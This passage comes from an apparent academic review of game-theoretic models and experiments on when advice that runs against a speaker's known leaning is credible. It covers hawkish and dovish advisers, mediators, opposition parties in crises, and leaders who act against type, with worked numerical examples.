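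The Russian government, by contrast, was known to favour Serbia. If Chernomyrdin had thought that NATO was bluffing, he would probably have said so, which gave Milosevic reason to believe his warning. Kydd goes further in a 2002 working paper, claiming that NATO sought a mediator biased against itself because only such a person could convince Milosevic of NATO's resolve. NATO had trouble conveying that resolve directly because President Clinton had ruled out a ground invasion when the bombing began.

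The Kosovo case may not fit the model, however. Andrew Stigler's dissenting account in *International Security*, which Kydd cites, also holds that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then. If so, Chernomyrdin was not the sympathetic messenger the model requires, and if the threat of invasion was unimportant, his message did not matter much. Milosevic could also have concluded from the visit that Russia would not help him, which would have given him a reason to settle even if he learned nothing about NATO's plans. The Falklands case is weak evidence too, since Galtieri may have had other reasons to think Britain would not fight, and the account of his reply comes from Haig.

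Kydd finds some wider support in Christopher Gelpi's statistical study of crises between 1918 and 1988. States that challenged the status quo did worse when the mediator was their own ally, which is consistent with the idea that allies are better at persuading them to give way. But Kydd acknowledges that many of these mediators were great powers that could also threaten or reward the challengers, so the result does not show that challengers gave way because of the information the mediators gave them.

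Good messengers may be rare in any case. Haig judged British resolve correctly partly because he had worked with British officials for years, but Kydd thinks this long association also made him sympathetic to them and so useless to the Argentines. A leader may have the same problem with her own officials, because the person who knows an enemy best has often spent years dealing with it, and colleagues may suspect that he now shares its point of view.

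### Advice given for the sake of reputation

The main objection to trusting advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning is that advisers know how leaders interpret it. If a hawk's "no" is especially credible, a hawk who wants to seem fair-minded has a reason to say "no" sometimes when he does not mean it.

The threshold example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the hawk with a threshold of 0.30 gains reputation whenever he advises restraint, and that this gain is measured in the same units as the strength of the case. If he says "no", he gives up a war that is worth the strength of the case minus 0.30 to him, so he will say "no" whenever the case is weaker than 0.30 plus the gain to his reputation.

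| Gain to his reputation from saying "no" | He says "no" to every case below | Share of his "no"s that mislead the leader | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% | Proof |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0% | Proof |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 10% | 11 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 25% | 3.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 36% | 2.2 |

(The ratio here is the chance that he says "no" when the leader would want restraint, divided by the chance that he says it when she would want war.)

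A mild concern for reputation helps the leader, because the hawk now opposes some of the wars between 0.30 and 0.45 that he would have supported and she would have regretted. Once the gain is above 0.15, he also opposes some wars that she would want. At a gain of 0.30, he gives the same advice as the dove with a threshold of 0.60, although everyone still thinks of him as a hawk. A leader who then takes his "no" as proof against a war will be wrong a quarter of the time.

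Even an unbiased adviser may distort his advice to avoid seeming biased. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), which Migrow and colleagues describe as a study of an adviser "motivated to appear impartial", models this problem. The adviser wants what the decision maker wants, but she suspects that he may be biased. He wants her to trust him, if only so that his advice will count in future, so he avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true. If he cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information.

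A numerical example shows how the likelihood ratio falls. A leader thinks that force is as likely to be wise as not, and that her adviser is equally likely to be fair-minded or a hawk who always recommends war. A fair-minded adviser reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. If he reports his reading honestly, advice against war has a likelihood ratio of 4. It also proves that he is fair-minded, since a hawk would never give it. If the adviser recommends war, her estimate of the chance that he is fair-minded drops from one half to one third.

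If the fair-minded adviser protects himself by replacing half of his recommendations for war with advice against it, he advises restraint in 90% of unwise cases and 60% of wise ones, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. Recommending war also becomes more damaging, because the leader now sees only a one-in-five chance that someone who does so is fair-minded. The more often fair-minded advisers give in to this pressure, the stronger it becomes for the rest. If they always advised against war, the ratio would be 1 and the leader would learn nothing from their advice.

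This objection should worry a leader less when the adviser has more to lose by giving insincere advice. If a hawk advises against war and the leader listens, he doesn't get the war he wanted, and that should keep him fairly honest when the case for war is strong. But he gives up nothing if he expects her to fight anyway, or expects other hawks to persuade her. He can then have both the war and a reputation for balance. Advice against an adviser's leaning therefore deserves the most credit when he believed it might decide whether the leader went to war.

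Officials care what the record shows about their advice. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, recounts that Chester Bowles, a dove in John F. Kennedy's State Department, argued against the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and leaked his memorandum to the press after the invasion failed. Robert McNamara labelled his memoranda "draft recommendations" and revised them once the president had decided, so that no disagreement between them would appear in the files. Bowles's advice fit his leaning, and both men may have been sincere at the time. But their behaviour shows why a written dissent can have uses besides persuading the leader, and why later readers may struggle to tell what an adviser really recommended.

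An adviser can make his advice more credible by making a sacrifice for it, such as resigning. In Malis's model, resignation is informative because an adviser gives up more by leaving a leader who listens than by leaving one who does not. William Perry considered resigning as defense secretary when Bill Clinton overruled him on the pace of NATO's expansion into eastern Europe, but he stayed because he thought Clinton had given him a fair hearing. James Mattis resigned from the same post in 2018 after Donald Trump refused to reconsider withdrawing American troops from Syria. Malis infers that Mattis had concluded he could no longer influence Trump's decisions.

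### Leaders who choose advisers by their leaning

A leader who picks her own advisers can also use their leanings to influence a foreign rival. In Malis's model, she appoints an adviser before any crisis begins. The rival, knowing whom she appointed, then decides whether to challenge her country. If it does, the adviser learns whether fighting back is worthwhile and advises her privately.

Malis represents hawkishness as the chance that the adviser will recommend force whatever he learns. Suppose this chance is 20%, and fighting back is worthwhile after half of all challenges. The adviser then recommends force in all of the worthwhile cases and a fifth of the others, which is 60% of the total. A leader who follows his advice fights back more often than the 50% she would with an unbiased adviser, so foreign governments have more reason to leave her country alone. But she makes the right decision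 only 90% of the time, while with an unbiased adviser she would always make it.

Like the hawk in the threshold example, this adviser tells the leader to concede only when fighting is not worthwhile, so that advice is proof. His advice to fight is weaker evidence, and she may have her own view of the facts to weigh against it. If her view is right 80% of the time and she thinks fighting would be a mistake, she should defer to him only if the chance that he would recommend force regardless is at most 25%. If she is right only 60% of the time, that limit rises to 67%. An experienced leader will therefore overrule a hawk more readily, and foreign governments that know this will be less afraid of the hawks she appoints.

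Malis concludes that leaders who care enough about deterring attack will appoint hawks, whichever party they come from, and that they will never appoint doves. The conclusion about doves depends on the adviser's job. Malis notes that David Lindsey, who modelled ambassadors, found that leaders should prefer dovish ones, because an ambassador has to convince a foreign government while an adviser talks to his own leader. Malis also considers only one adviser, so he doesn't establish whether a leader with several should include a dove.

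He compares the model with appointments of defence ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. He classes parties as hawkish or dovish by their manifestos' positions on the military, peace and foreign alliances, relative to the other parties in the same election. Leaders from dovish parties had a defence minister from a hawkish party in 24% of the years they governed, while leaders from hawkish parties had one from a dovish party in 9%. Leaders from dovish parties were also more likely to have a minister with no party (19%, compared with 6%). In the United States, Democratic presidents had a Republican defense secretary for nearly half of their 37 years in office between 1947 and 2024, while Republican presidents never appointed a Democrat in their 40 years.

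The size of the difference depends on how one counts. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2023), an earlier draft of the same article with data on 51 democracies from 1966 to 2018, reported figures of 26% and 14% outside the United States. The draft showed the same pattern as the later version, but a smaller gap.

These figures show whom leaders appointed but not why. In a coalition government, a hawkish party may get the defence ministry because it bargained for it. A minister's party is also a rough guide to his own leaning. Malis warns that it would be hard to test whether hawkish ministers deter attacks, because leaders may appoint them when they already expect trouble. If his explanation is right, though, many leaders have a hawkish adviser for reasons unrelated to candid advice, and the appointment also gives them a credible source of advice against war.

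Migrow and colleagues instead ask whether a leader making appointments should consult an adviser who shares her aims, a better-informed one who does not, or both. The leader in their model has some evidence and must choose a policy on a scale, such as how many troops to send. Each adviser also has one piece of evidence, and each prefers a somewhat higher or lower policy than the leader does. The aligned adviser's evidence is less reliable than the other's.

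Whether a better-informed adviser tells the truth depends on how far his report will move a leader's decision. Suppose he wants a policy 0.12 higher than she does, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she consults only him, a false report raises her decision by 0.25, which leaves it 0.13 above what he wants. The truth leaves it 0.12 below, which is slightly closer, so he tells the truth. Now suppose she also consults an adviser who shares her preferences but whose evidence is distorted a fifth of the time. Because she has more evidence to weigh, each report moves her less, by about 0.23 on average. A lie now leaves her decision only about 0.11 above what the better-informed adviser wants, so he starts to lie.

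She would do better to send the aligned adviser away. In the fixed-tilt examples, by contrast, a second adviser with independent errors could only improve her decisions, because the first adviser did not change what he said when the second one arrived. If the better-informed adviser's bias rises above 0.125, he will lie even when he is alone with her, and she should consult the aligned adviser instead. So as the better-informed adviser's bias grows, she should go from consulting both advisers to consulting only him, and finally to consulting only the aligned adviser.

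Migrow and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why new leaders whose views differ sharply from their predecessors' replace experienced officials. They also consider a leader who does not know whether the better-informed adviser shares her aims. If she becomes more confident that he does, she may move from consulting him alone to consulting both advisers. A new leader might therefore rely at first on the experienced officials she inherits, and add loyal advisers once she has learned more about those officials' aims.

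## Models of opposition parties and leaders who act against type

Politicians who take a public position on a war have to consider the next election. An opposition party usually wants the government to look bad, so voters and foreign rivals expect it to find fault and may learn something when it doesn't. They may also learn from a leader who goes against his own record, such as a lifelong hawk who offers concessions. In both cases the politician has his own reasons for speaking, as a strategic adviser does, but he can't limit what he says to one listener.

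### Why an opposition party would back a threat

Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, showed that open competition between a government and its opposition can make war less likely. Quincy Wright had argued in *A Study of War* that democracies are at a disadvantage when they threaten autocracies, because critics at home can raise doubts about whether the government will act. In Schultz's model, a government and an opposition party both declare whether they support using force to change the status quo. The foreign rival hears both declarations before deciding what to do, and voters later judge the two parties by the outcome.

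The opposition in this model knows as much as the government about how a war would go, and both parties care only about winning office. Suppose, for illustration, that the opposition's share of the vote changes by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | The threat succeeds | The threat fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition backed it | −2 | +1 |
| Opposition opposed it | −6 | +8 |

An opposition party that would gain from the government's failure backs a threat only when it thinks failure is unlikely. A success helps the government whatever the opposition said, but it hurts the opposition less if the opposition backed the threat. A failure helps the opposition most if it can say that it warned against the threat. With an 80% chance of success, the opposition expects to lose 1.4 points by backing the threat and 3.2 by opposing it, so it backs the threat. With a 50% chance, it expects to lose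 half a point by backing the threat and to gain 1 by opposing it, so it opposes the threat. It switches from opposing to backing when the chance of success rises above about 64%.

The rival can use this. Suppose half the governments that might threaten it would fight if it resisted, and the other half would back down. The rival gives way only if it is at least 60% sure that the government would fight. A government that would back down gains 2 from a successful bluff and loses 1 if the rival calls the bluff.

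If there is no opposition, every government that would fight makes a threat, and two-thirds of the others bluff. The rival is then 60% sure that a threat is genuine, and it gives way a third of the time. The rival would resist every threat if more governments bluffed, and would always give way if fewer did, in which case they would all bluff. If there is an opposition that endorses 90% of genuine threats and 20% of bluffs, and criticises the rest, a genuine threat is 4.5 times as likely as a bluff to be endorsed, and a bluff is eight times as likely as a genuine threat to be criticised.

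| | No opposition | With an opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of governments that would back down but threaten anyway | 67% | 8% |
| Share of all governments that make a threat | 83% | 54% |
| Share of threats that the rival resists | 67% | 13% |
| Chance of war | 33% | 4% |

The government still bluffs sometimes. If it never did, the rival would yield even to threats that the opposition criticized, and the government would gain by bluffing again. But the government makes fewer threats, and the rival resists fewer of them. The chance of war drops so much because the example assumes that the opposition has good information and a clear tendency to act on it.

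In his 2001 book *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, which grew out of this work, Schultz calls the two changes the *restraining effect* and the *confirmatory effect*. Governments that expect criticism at home make threats more selectively, and threats that the opposition endorses are more convincing. A later section covers his tests of these predictions on crisis data. An autocrat can also produce a show of unity, but a rival learns little from support that the government could have coerced.

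In Schultz's model, the opposition's endorsement of a threat is credible because its rivalry with the government gives it a reason to object, even if the two parties have the same leanings. A dove's advice to fight, by contrast, is credible because it goes against the dove's leaning. If the opposition is also dovish, it has two reasons to object, so its endorsement should count for more. If it is more hawkish than the government, it may endorse a threat just because it likes threats, so the foreign rival should give that endorsement less weight.

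### Oppositions that fear a victory

Levy and Mabe argue in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* that an opposition party with some chance of preventing a war may try to do so because it expects the country to win, and a victory can strengthen the government for years. They therefore dispute the idea that an opposition will support a war it expects to go well.

In July 1914 the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed war against Serbia for this kind of reason. He feared that victory would concentrate power in Vienna and that annexing Serbian territory would weaken the Hungarians by bringing more Slavs into the empire. He agreed to war only after the Austrians promised to annex nothing. A foreign observer would have been wrong to take his early opposition as a sign that Austria-Hungary expected to lose.

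Rally effects, in which leaders often become more popular at the start of a crisis or war, create a related problem. If every opposition party joined the rally, the rival could learn nothing from its support. Schultz replies that these effects tend to be temporary and are smaller when the opposition withholds its support. Levy and Mabe respond that if a party can shrink the government's gains by objecting, it has a reason to object even to a war that would be popular.

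In the bluffing example, suppose that the opposition criticizes 40% of genuine threats instead of 10%, because it fears that the government will benefit from them. The likelihood ratio of its criticism falls from 8 to 2, while that of its endorsement falls only from 4.5 to 3. When an opposition has more reasons to object, its criticism is weaker evidence of a bluff, but a rival should still take its support as a sign that the threat is genuine.

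Real parties also take positions less clear than "yes" or "no". Levy and Mabe note that before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, many Democrats went on record against war but voted to let the president use force if necessary. Before the War of 1812, the American Federalists at first supported military preparations, hoping to deter Britain, and then opposed the war. A rival who heard only their early position would have overestimated their willingness to fight.

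Schultz also assumes that the opposition cannot stop a war or affect how it ends. Shea, Teo and Levy drop this assumption in *Opposition Politics and International Crises* (2014). In their model, the opposition controls some political resources and uses them to push government policy toward its own partisan interests. They illustrate the model with the Quasi-War of 1798 between the United States and France.

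A rival has a second reason to watch the opposition if the government needs opposition votes to pay for a war. If the opposition announces that it will refuse those votes, the rival can stand firm even if it thinks the opposition knows nothing about the war's prospects, because the government may be unable to fight. An endorsement may likewise frighten the rival because it supplies the votes. When a rival gives way after an opposition endorses a threat, its behaviour alone does not show whether it was responding to the votes or to what the endorsement suggested about the war's prospects.

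Arena (2015), in *Crisis bargaining, domestic opposition, and tragic wars*, models an opposition that wants both to win elections and to serve the national interest. The opposition sometimes chooses not to argue for peace even when arguing for it would prevent war, and Arena attributes the most tragic outcomes in the model to the opposition's concern for the national interest. So a lack of criticism does not always mean that the opposition expects the war to go well.

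### Can an endorsement be cheap talk?

In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin while Thomas Dewey was running against President Harry Truman. The Truman administration repeatedly sent a senior official, Robert Lovett, to see Dewey's advisers to make sure Dewey would endorse its handling of the crisis. Ramsay (2004) asks in *Politics at the Water's Edge* why the Soviet government should have cared what Dewey said, since he had no power over policy.

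Ramsay objects that Schultz explains why a rival state believes an opposition's statements only by assuming that those statements are costly. But an opposition can't mobilize troops or sign an alliance. It also can't easily incur *audience costs*, the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a public threat and then backing down, because it has no policy of its own to back down from. Nor can its claims about a war be verified. Ramsay therefore tries to explain why voters and rivals would believe an opposition whose statements aren't costly in themselves.

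In his model, leaders differ in their competence at foreign policy, which he measures by the losses the country would suffer in a war under each leader, from 0 for the most competent to 1 for the least. The opposition knows how competent the current leader is, but voters and the rival country do not. The opposition first decides whether to endorse the leader. The rival then offers a share of what is in dispute, the leader accepts the offer or fights, and the country holds an election.

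If only voters were listening, the opposition would always criticize the leader, since that could only help it win. If only the rival state were listening, the opposition would always endorse him, since the rival makes better offers to leaders it thinks are competent. Listeners would learn nothing in either case. When both are listening, either lie hurts the opposition, because false criticism gets the country a worse offer and false praise helps the leader keep his job.

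Ramsay concludes that an honest equilibrium can exist, in which the opposition endorses leaders above a certain level of competence and criticizes the rest. He requires several things for this:

- The opposition must speak in public and know more about the leader than its listeners do.
- It must care about both the election and the settlement. Ramsay finds that an opposition that cares too much about either one has no influence on anyone.
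- When a leader is poor enough to accept any offer, criticizing him must gain the opposition more than it costs the country.
- The offer that follows an endorsement must be good enough for even the most competent leader to accept it, so that an endorsement never leads to war.

In one of Ramsay's numerical examples, the opposition gives equal weight to the settlement and the election, and endorses only the most competent 18% of leaders. The rival offers 33% of the prize to an endorsed leader and 18% to one without an endorsement. Even when these conditions hold, there is another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the opposition. He excludes it with a further assumption about how listeners interpret unexpected statements.

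The proof seems to have a gap, however. Ramsay puts the dividing line at the leader whom the opposition is equally willing to endorse or criticize. Criticism leads to a poor offer and then a war, and a war costs less under a more competent leader. The opposition should therefore prefer to criticize leaders slightly more competent than the one at the line, but it is supposed to endorse them.

Two audiences can still keep an opposition honest under a different assumption. Suppose the rival backs down if the opposition endorses the government's threat and resists otherwise. The numbers below show how much the opposition thinks each outcome is worth to the country.

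| | The leader would fight | The leader would back down |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition endorses, rival gives way | 10 | 10 |
| Opposition criticizes, rival resists | −5 (war) | 0 (retreat) |
| Gain from endorsing | 15 | 10 |

If the opposition loses votes that it values at 12 by endorsing a leader, it will endorse one who would fight and criticize one who would back down, so the rival can believe the endorsement. The value of the lost votes has to be between 10 and 15. Below 10, the opposition endorses every leader, and above 15, it endorses none. Both outcomes agree with Ramsay's view that a single-minded opposition has no influence.

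The result depends on the opposition thinking that war is worse than retreat. The leader who would fight must think the opposite, or he would back down. If the opposition agreed with him and valued the war at +2, it would gain only 8 from endorsing him, compared with 10 from endorsing a leader who was bluffing. It would then have more reason to endorse the bluff, and no loss of votes could keep it honest. In this example, at least, an opposition's endorsement is credible only if the opposition is more dovish than the leader it endorses. Ramsay's model leaves out such differences in policy preferences, but he suggests adding them as an extension.

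### When voters trust a hawk to make peace

Menachem Begin opposed giving up land for peace for ten years, and then as Israel's prime minister he returned the whole of Sinai to Egypt. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain why voters might accept such a policy more readily from a hawk than from a dove. (The *American Economic Review* published a later version in 1998, the year in which Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter's article on the same puzzle, *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, also appeared.)

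In their explanation, leaders know more than voters about what a policy will achieve. A prime minister, unlike most citizens, sees intelligence on whether a neighbour would keep the peace in return for territory. Everyone would favour more concessions if they knew concessions would work, but hawks and doves would still disagree about how many to make.

In one version of the model, the leader proposes a change and the public approves or rejects it. Suppose the facts favour concessions 20% of the time, a harder line 20% of the time and no change the remaining 60%. The median voter wants policy to follow the facts. A hawk is in office, and voters know how hawkish he is.

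| What the facts favour | How often | What the hawk proposes | What voters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 20% | Concessions | Approve |
| No change | 60% | A harder line | Reject |
| A harder line | 20% | A harder line | Reject |

When the hawk proposes concessions, voters can be certain that the facts favour concessions, because he would not have proposed them otherwise. When he proposes a harder line, the chance that the facts favour it is only 20/80, or 25%, so voters turn him down even when a harder line is needed. A dove could have persuaded them in those cases, because voters would know he does not call for a harder line lightly.

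Three conditions produce this pattern. The facts must sometimes favour concessions strongly enough to overcome the hawk's leaning, or he would never propose any. His leaning must also be strong enough that he asks for a harder line when nothing calls for one, which makes voters distrust him. Each kind of unusual situation must arise less than a third of the time. Above that, a hawk's request for a harder line would be justified more often than not, so voters would approve it, and leaders of either kind could get either policy through.

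This is close to the earlier example of the strategic hawk, whose opposition to war is proof but whose support for it is only weak evidence. Cukierman and Tommasi note that Calvert's result is very similar to theirs, although he assumed the adviser's bias and they derive the leader's behaviour from what he wants. Unlike someone who only gives advice, their leader is also committed to carrying out the policy he proposes if voters approve it.

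### When voters are unsure how hawkish the leader is

Voters often cannot tell whether a surprising proposal reflects new facts or a change in the party that makes it. For instance, the moderates in a hawkish party may have won an internal fight and moved its policy toward concessions, although nothing has changed abroad. The other version of Cukierman and Tommasi's model allows both the facts and the party to change. The governing party announces its policy before an election, and voters see the policy but neither change.

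If a hawkish government moves its platform one step toward concessions, it wins support by getting closer to voters in the centre. But voters also infer that the facts may now favour concessions, which makes them more sympathetic to the dovish party. The government gains on balance only if the first effect is larger.

Which effect is larger depends on what usually causes such moves. If the variance of party positions is three times that of the facts, voters attribute most of the move to internal politics. Their own preferred policy shifts only half a step toward concessions for each step the government takes, and the government gains. If the variance of the facts is three times that of party positions, voters shift a step and a half, further than the government, and the dovish party benefits. Voters can shift further because, in the model, the government's platform reflects only half of any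 change in what the governing party thinks best.

A hawkish government wins votes by moving toward peace only if voters attribute the move more to the party's preferences than to circumstances. When this holds, Cukierman and Tommasi find that hawks are more likely than doves to carry out very dovish policies, while moderately dovish policies still come mostly from doves. Very dovish policies are rare under either party because circumstances seldom justify them. Reversals become more likely when leaders care more about holding office, when the parties' positions are closer together, and when the median voter's position is easier to predict.

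Their evidence is mostly about economic policy. Carlos Menem, the leader of Argentina's traditionally protectionist Peronists, privatized state firms and opened the economy with little loss of support. They also cite a volume in which only 3 of 13 cases of market reform happened under right-wing governments. This count is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if they compared it with how often the right was in power. They acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher carried out such reforms in Britain without going against type.

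### Who should make the first offer to an enemy?

An offer of peace also depends on whether the other side responds. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that do not trust each other and try to find out over two periods whether they can cooperate. Neither knows at first what the other wants. One state has a hawkish party and a dovish party, and its voters choose between them after seeing the first period's outcome. The parties' leanings are only averages, so a leader from the hawkish party may be quite moderate.

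Schultz finds that when trust is low and continued conflict is damaging, a moderate leader from the hawkish party is the most likely to begin cooperation. An extreme hawk has little wish to try, and the election gives a moderate dove a reason to hold back.

Suppose that half of the leaders in each party are moderates and half are extremists, and that voters prefer moderates. Extreme hawks never offer to cooperate, extreme doves always do, and moderates from both parties offer half the time.

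| | Chance he is a moderate if he cooperates | Chance he is a moderate if he stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader from the hawkish party | 100% | 33% |
| Leader from the dovish party | 33% | 100% |

A moderate hawk can prove to voters that he is moderate by cooperating with the enemy. A moderate dove looks like an extremist if he cooperates, so he must stand firm to reassure them, even when he believes that the enemy would respond well to cooperation.

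Schultz finds that dovish leaders are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run, so a hawk's offer is more likely to go unanswered. But if both sides begin to cooperate, their cooperation is most likely to last when a hawk started it. A plausible reason is that a dovish successor would have little wish to undo a hawk's agreement, while a hawkish successor might well undo a dove's.

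### Is the policy right, or is the leader a moderate?

People who see a hawk offer concessions can conclude that the facts favour concessions, or that he is less hawkish than they thought. Voters in the referendum example can draw only the first conclusion, because they know exactly how hawkish he is. Voters in the election version and in Schultz's model can draw either, and each conclusion weakens the case for the other.

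Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance that concessions are wise and a 50% chance that their hawkish leader is secretly a moderate. A hardliner would offer concessions only when they are wise, and then only half the time. A moderate would always offer them when they are wise and 40% of the time when they are not. If the leader offers concessions, the chance that he is a moderate rises from 50% to 84%, and the chance that concessions are wise rises from 20% to 48%.

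These averages combine different judgments. A voter certain that the leader was a hardliner would now be certain that concessions were wise, while one certain that he was a moderate would put the chance at only 38%. So the more a leader's change of course persuades people that he was never really a hawk, the less they learn from it about the policy.

Different audiences also need different information. Someone voting on a peace treaty wants to know whether the treaty is a good idea, while someone deciding whether to re-elect the leader may care more about how moderate he is. A foreign government may care most about whether he intends to keep his side of an agreement, so it could rightly trust a moderate hawk even if his offer was foolish.

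If leaders gain votes by seeming moderate, they have a reason to act against type when the facts do not warrant it. Return to the moderate hawk who proves that he is moderate by cooperating, and suppose that cooperation is wise half the time and that he always knows when. If he also cooperates in some of the unwise cases to improve his image, his offers become less informative about the policy:

| Share of unwise cases in which a moderate hawk cooperates | Likelihood ratio of his party's offer (that cooperation is wise) | Chance he is a moderate if he cooperates | Chance he is a moderate if he stands firm |
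|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Proof | 100% | 33% |
| 25% | 4 | 100% | 27% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, an offer still proves that the leader is moderate but gives no evidence about whether cooperation is wise, so a voter would be wrong to reason that "even a hawk thinks we should do this." The reputational reward does not shrink as the offers get worse, because extreme hawks still never make them. If extreme hawks also began making offers to improve their image, the reward would fall and voters would learn less about the leader.

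The same reward tempts a dove to use force. Trager and Vavreck (2011) conclude in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that American party leaders have reason to act according to type in Congress but against type as president, and that Democratic presidents sometimes have an incentive to fight wars they will not win. A dove's decision to fight is therefore weaker evidence for the war than his record would suggest. A dove's unwise war is in many cases more dangerous than a hawk's unwise offer, because a government can often withdraw an offer but cannot undo a war.

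How far a leader gives in to this temptation depends on when voters learn the results of his policy. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, voters choose before the policy has had its effects, so they can judge the leader only by what he proposes. In Schultz's model of peace offers, voters see how the enemy behaved before they vote. Suppose that seeming moderate gains a leader 10 points in the polls, and that he loses 15 if an unwise offer fails visibly before the election. Making the offer still helps him if the chance of such a failure is below two-thirds.

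Leaders also have less to fear from an unwise policy, whether or not it goes against type, if they can delay its consequences until after an election. Trager and Vavreck recount that in 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, urged Nixon to delay the end of the Vietnam War and the withdrawal of American troops so that any bad consequences would come too late to affect the 1972 election.

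## Experiments on how people respond to against-leaning advice

Historical records don't reliably show how much weight people give to against-leaning advice, because leaders choose when to act against their known leanings. If offering peace hurts a dove more at home than it hurts a hawk, a dove may wait until he expects the enemy to accept, which would make his offers look more successful than a hawk's. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the speaker at random.

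### Speakers who argue against their own interest

The early experiments came from social psychology and were not about war. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power the courts should have. When the criminal called for weaker courts, he persuaded hardly anyone. When he called for stronger courts, which would be bad for people like him, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

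The criminal had something to lose, so that experiment tested how listeners respond to a speaker's interests. A leaning can also come from honest belief, and Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated the two in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Their speaker was a politician discussing a conflict between business and the environment. Some participants learned about his background, which suggested he would see the issue one-sidedly. Others learned about his audience, whose views gave him a reason to hide his own. In both conditions, he changed more minds and seemed less biased when he took the side participants did not expect. Participants were also more likely to doubt his sincerity when he told an audience what it wanted to hear than when his views matched his background.

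This resembles the difference between a strategic adviser and one with a fixed leaning, and it suggests that ordinary listeners adjust somewhat for both. Neither experiment could show whether they adjusted enough, because the questions about courts and pollution had no correct answers to compare their judgments with.

### Whether listeners correct enough for a known bias

Laboratory games have correct answers. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang had people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to the receiver, who chose an action. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by an amount both players knew.

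The wider the gap between what the two players wanted, the less information the messages carried, as the theory predicts. But senders were more truthful than predicted, and receivers relied on their messages more. Both earned about as much on average as they would have in the theory's most informative equilibrium. The receivers' extra trust seems to have done them little harm, because the senders partly deserved it. A leader who placed the same trust in a more calculating adviser could do worse. If senders usually exaggerate by 1, a receiver who subtracts 1 from every message will do well, but her estimate will be 1 too high when a sender exaggerates by 2.

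### Presidents and opposition parties in an invented crisis

Trager and Vavreck tested the idea on American voters. Each respondent read an account of a crisis in which a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour, then rated the president's handling of it. The researchers randomly varied the president's party, what he said he would do, whether the opposition in Congress supported or sharply criticized him, and how the crisis ended. In one experiment, with about 10,400 people in autumn 2006, none of the accounts had the United States going to war. Another, with 2,500 people in October 2008, added accounts in which the president won or lost a war, with over 4,000 Americans killed in either case.

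The president's party stands in for his leaning here, since Americans tend to see Republicans as readier to use force. In a simple example, a third of crises are serious enough for both hawks and doves to fight, only hawks would fight in another third, and nobody would fight in the rest. If a Republican hawk stays out, a hawkish voter can be sure she would have stayed out too, but if a Democratic dove stays out, there is an even chance she would have fought. A dovish voter can be sure she would have fought a Democrat's war, but there is only an even chance she would have fought a Republican's.

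Across the whole sample, the results only partly fit this reasoning. After a failed war, 53% of respondents disapproved of a Republican president and 34% of a Democratic one, though the 12-point gap in approval was not statistically significant. When the president stayed out, his party made almost no difference to disapproval, which was 46% for a Republican and 48% for a Democrat. Party loyalty seems to have outweighed any inference about the facts. Only 17% of Democratic respondents approved of a Republican who stayed out, while 56% approved of a Democrat who did.

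Independents, who had no party to defend, responded as Trager and Vavreck expected:

| Share of independents who disapproved | Republican president | Democratic president |
|---|---|---|
| President stayed out | 23% | 65% |
| President fought and lost | 63% | 37% |

The gap over staying out is large, but only 47 independents read those accounts, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 70 points by a rough calculation. The evidence for the gap over a failed war is even weaker.

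A party label tells people more than whether a president tends to favor force, and many respondents in 2006 and 2008 were presumably thinking of George W. Bush and Iraq. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran another experiment with 664 students after the 2008 election, in which the president was always a Democrat and only his reputation as a hawk or a dove varied. The results closely matched those from the party experiments, which makes it more likely that respondents were reacting to the president's leaning toward or against force.

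Their tests of opposition support come closer to the position of an adviser, because the people speaking are not the ones who decide. In 2006, a Democratic president who stayed out gained 9 points of approval if Republicans in Congress supported him instead of criticizing him. A Republican who stayed out gained only 2 points from Democratic support. This might just mean that voters trust Republicans more on foreign policy, but in that case Republican support should also have helped a president who went to war. In 2008 it did not:

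| Change in approval if the opposition supports the president instead of criticizing him | President stays out | President goes to war |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans support a Democratic president | +10 | −4 |
| Democrats support a Republican president | −14 | +11 |

Support helped in the two cases where it went against the opposition's leaning. None of the four figures is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across them is. Groeling and Baum, whom Trager and Vavreck cite, likewise found that politicians' statements affected approval more when they went against the speaker's apparent political incentives.

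Opposition support had no detectable effect on approval overall. In Schultz's model, an opposition party's rivalry with the government is enough to make its endorsement informative, whichever way the party leans. These voters seem to have cared more about which party was speaking. But the audience for threats in his model is foreign governments, which may interpret the same support differently.

The experiments also show that voters can reward a dove for a bad decision. When Republicans criticized a Democratic president, 33% of respondents approved of him if he stayed out and 51% if he fought and lost. These figures come from small groups too, but they are consistent with a dove's temptation to use force to look less dovish, described in the previous section.

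### Advisers whose support a leader bargains for

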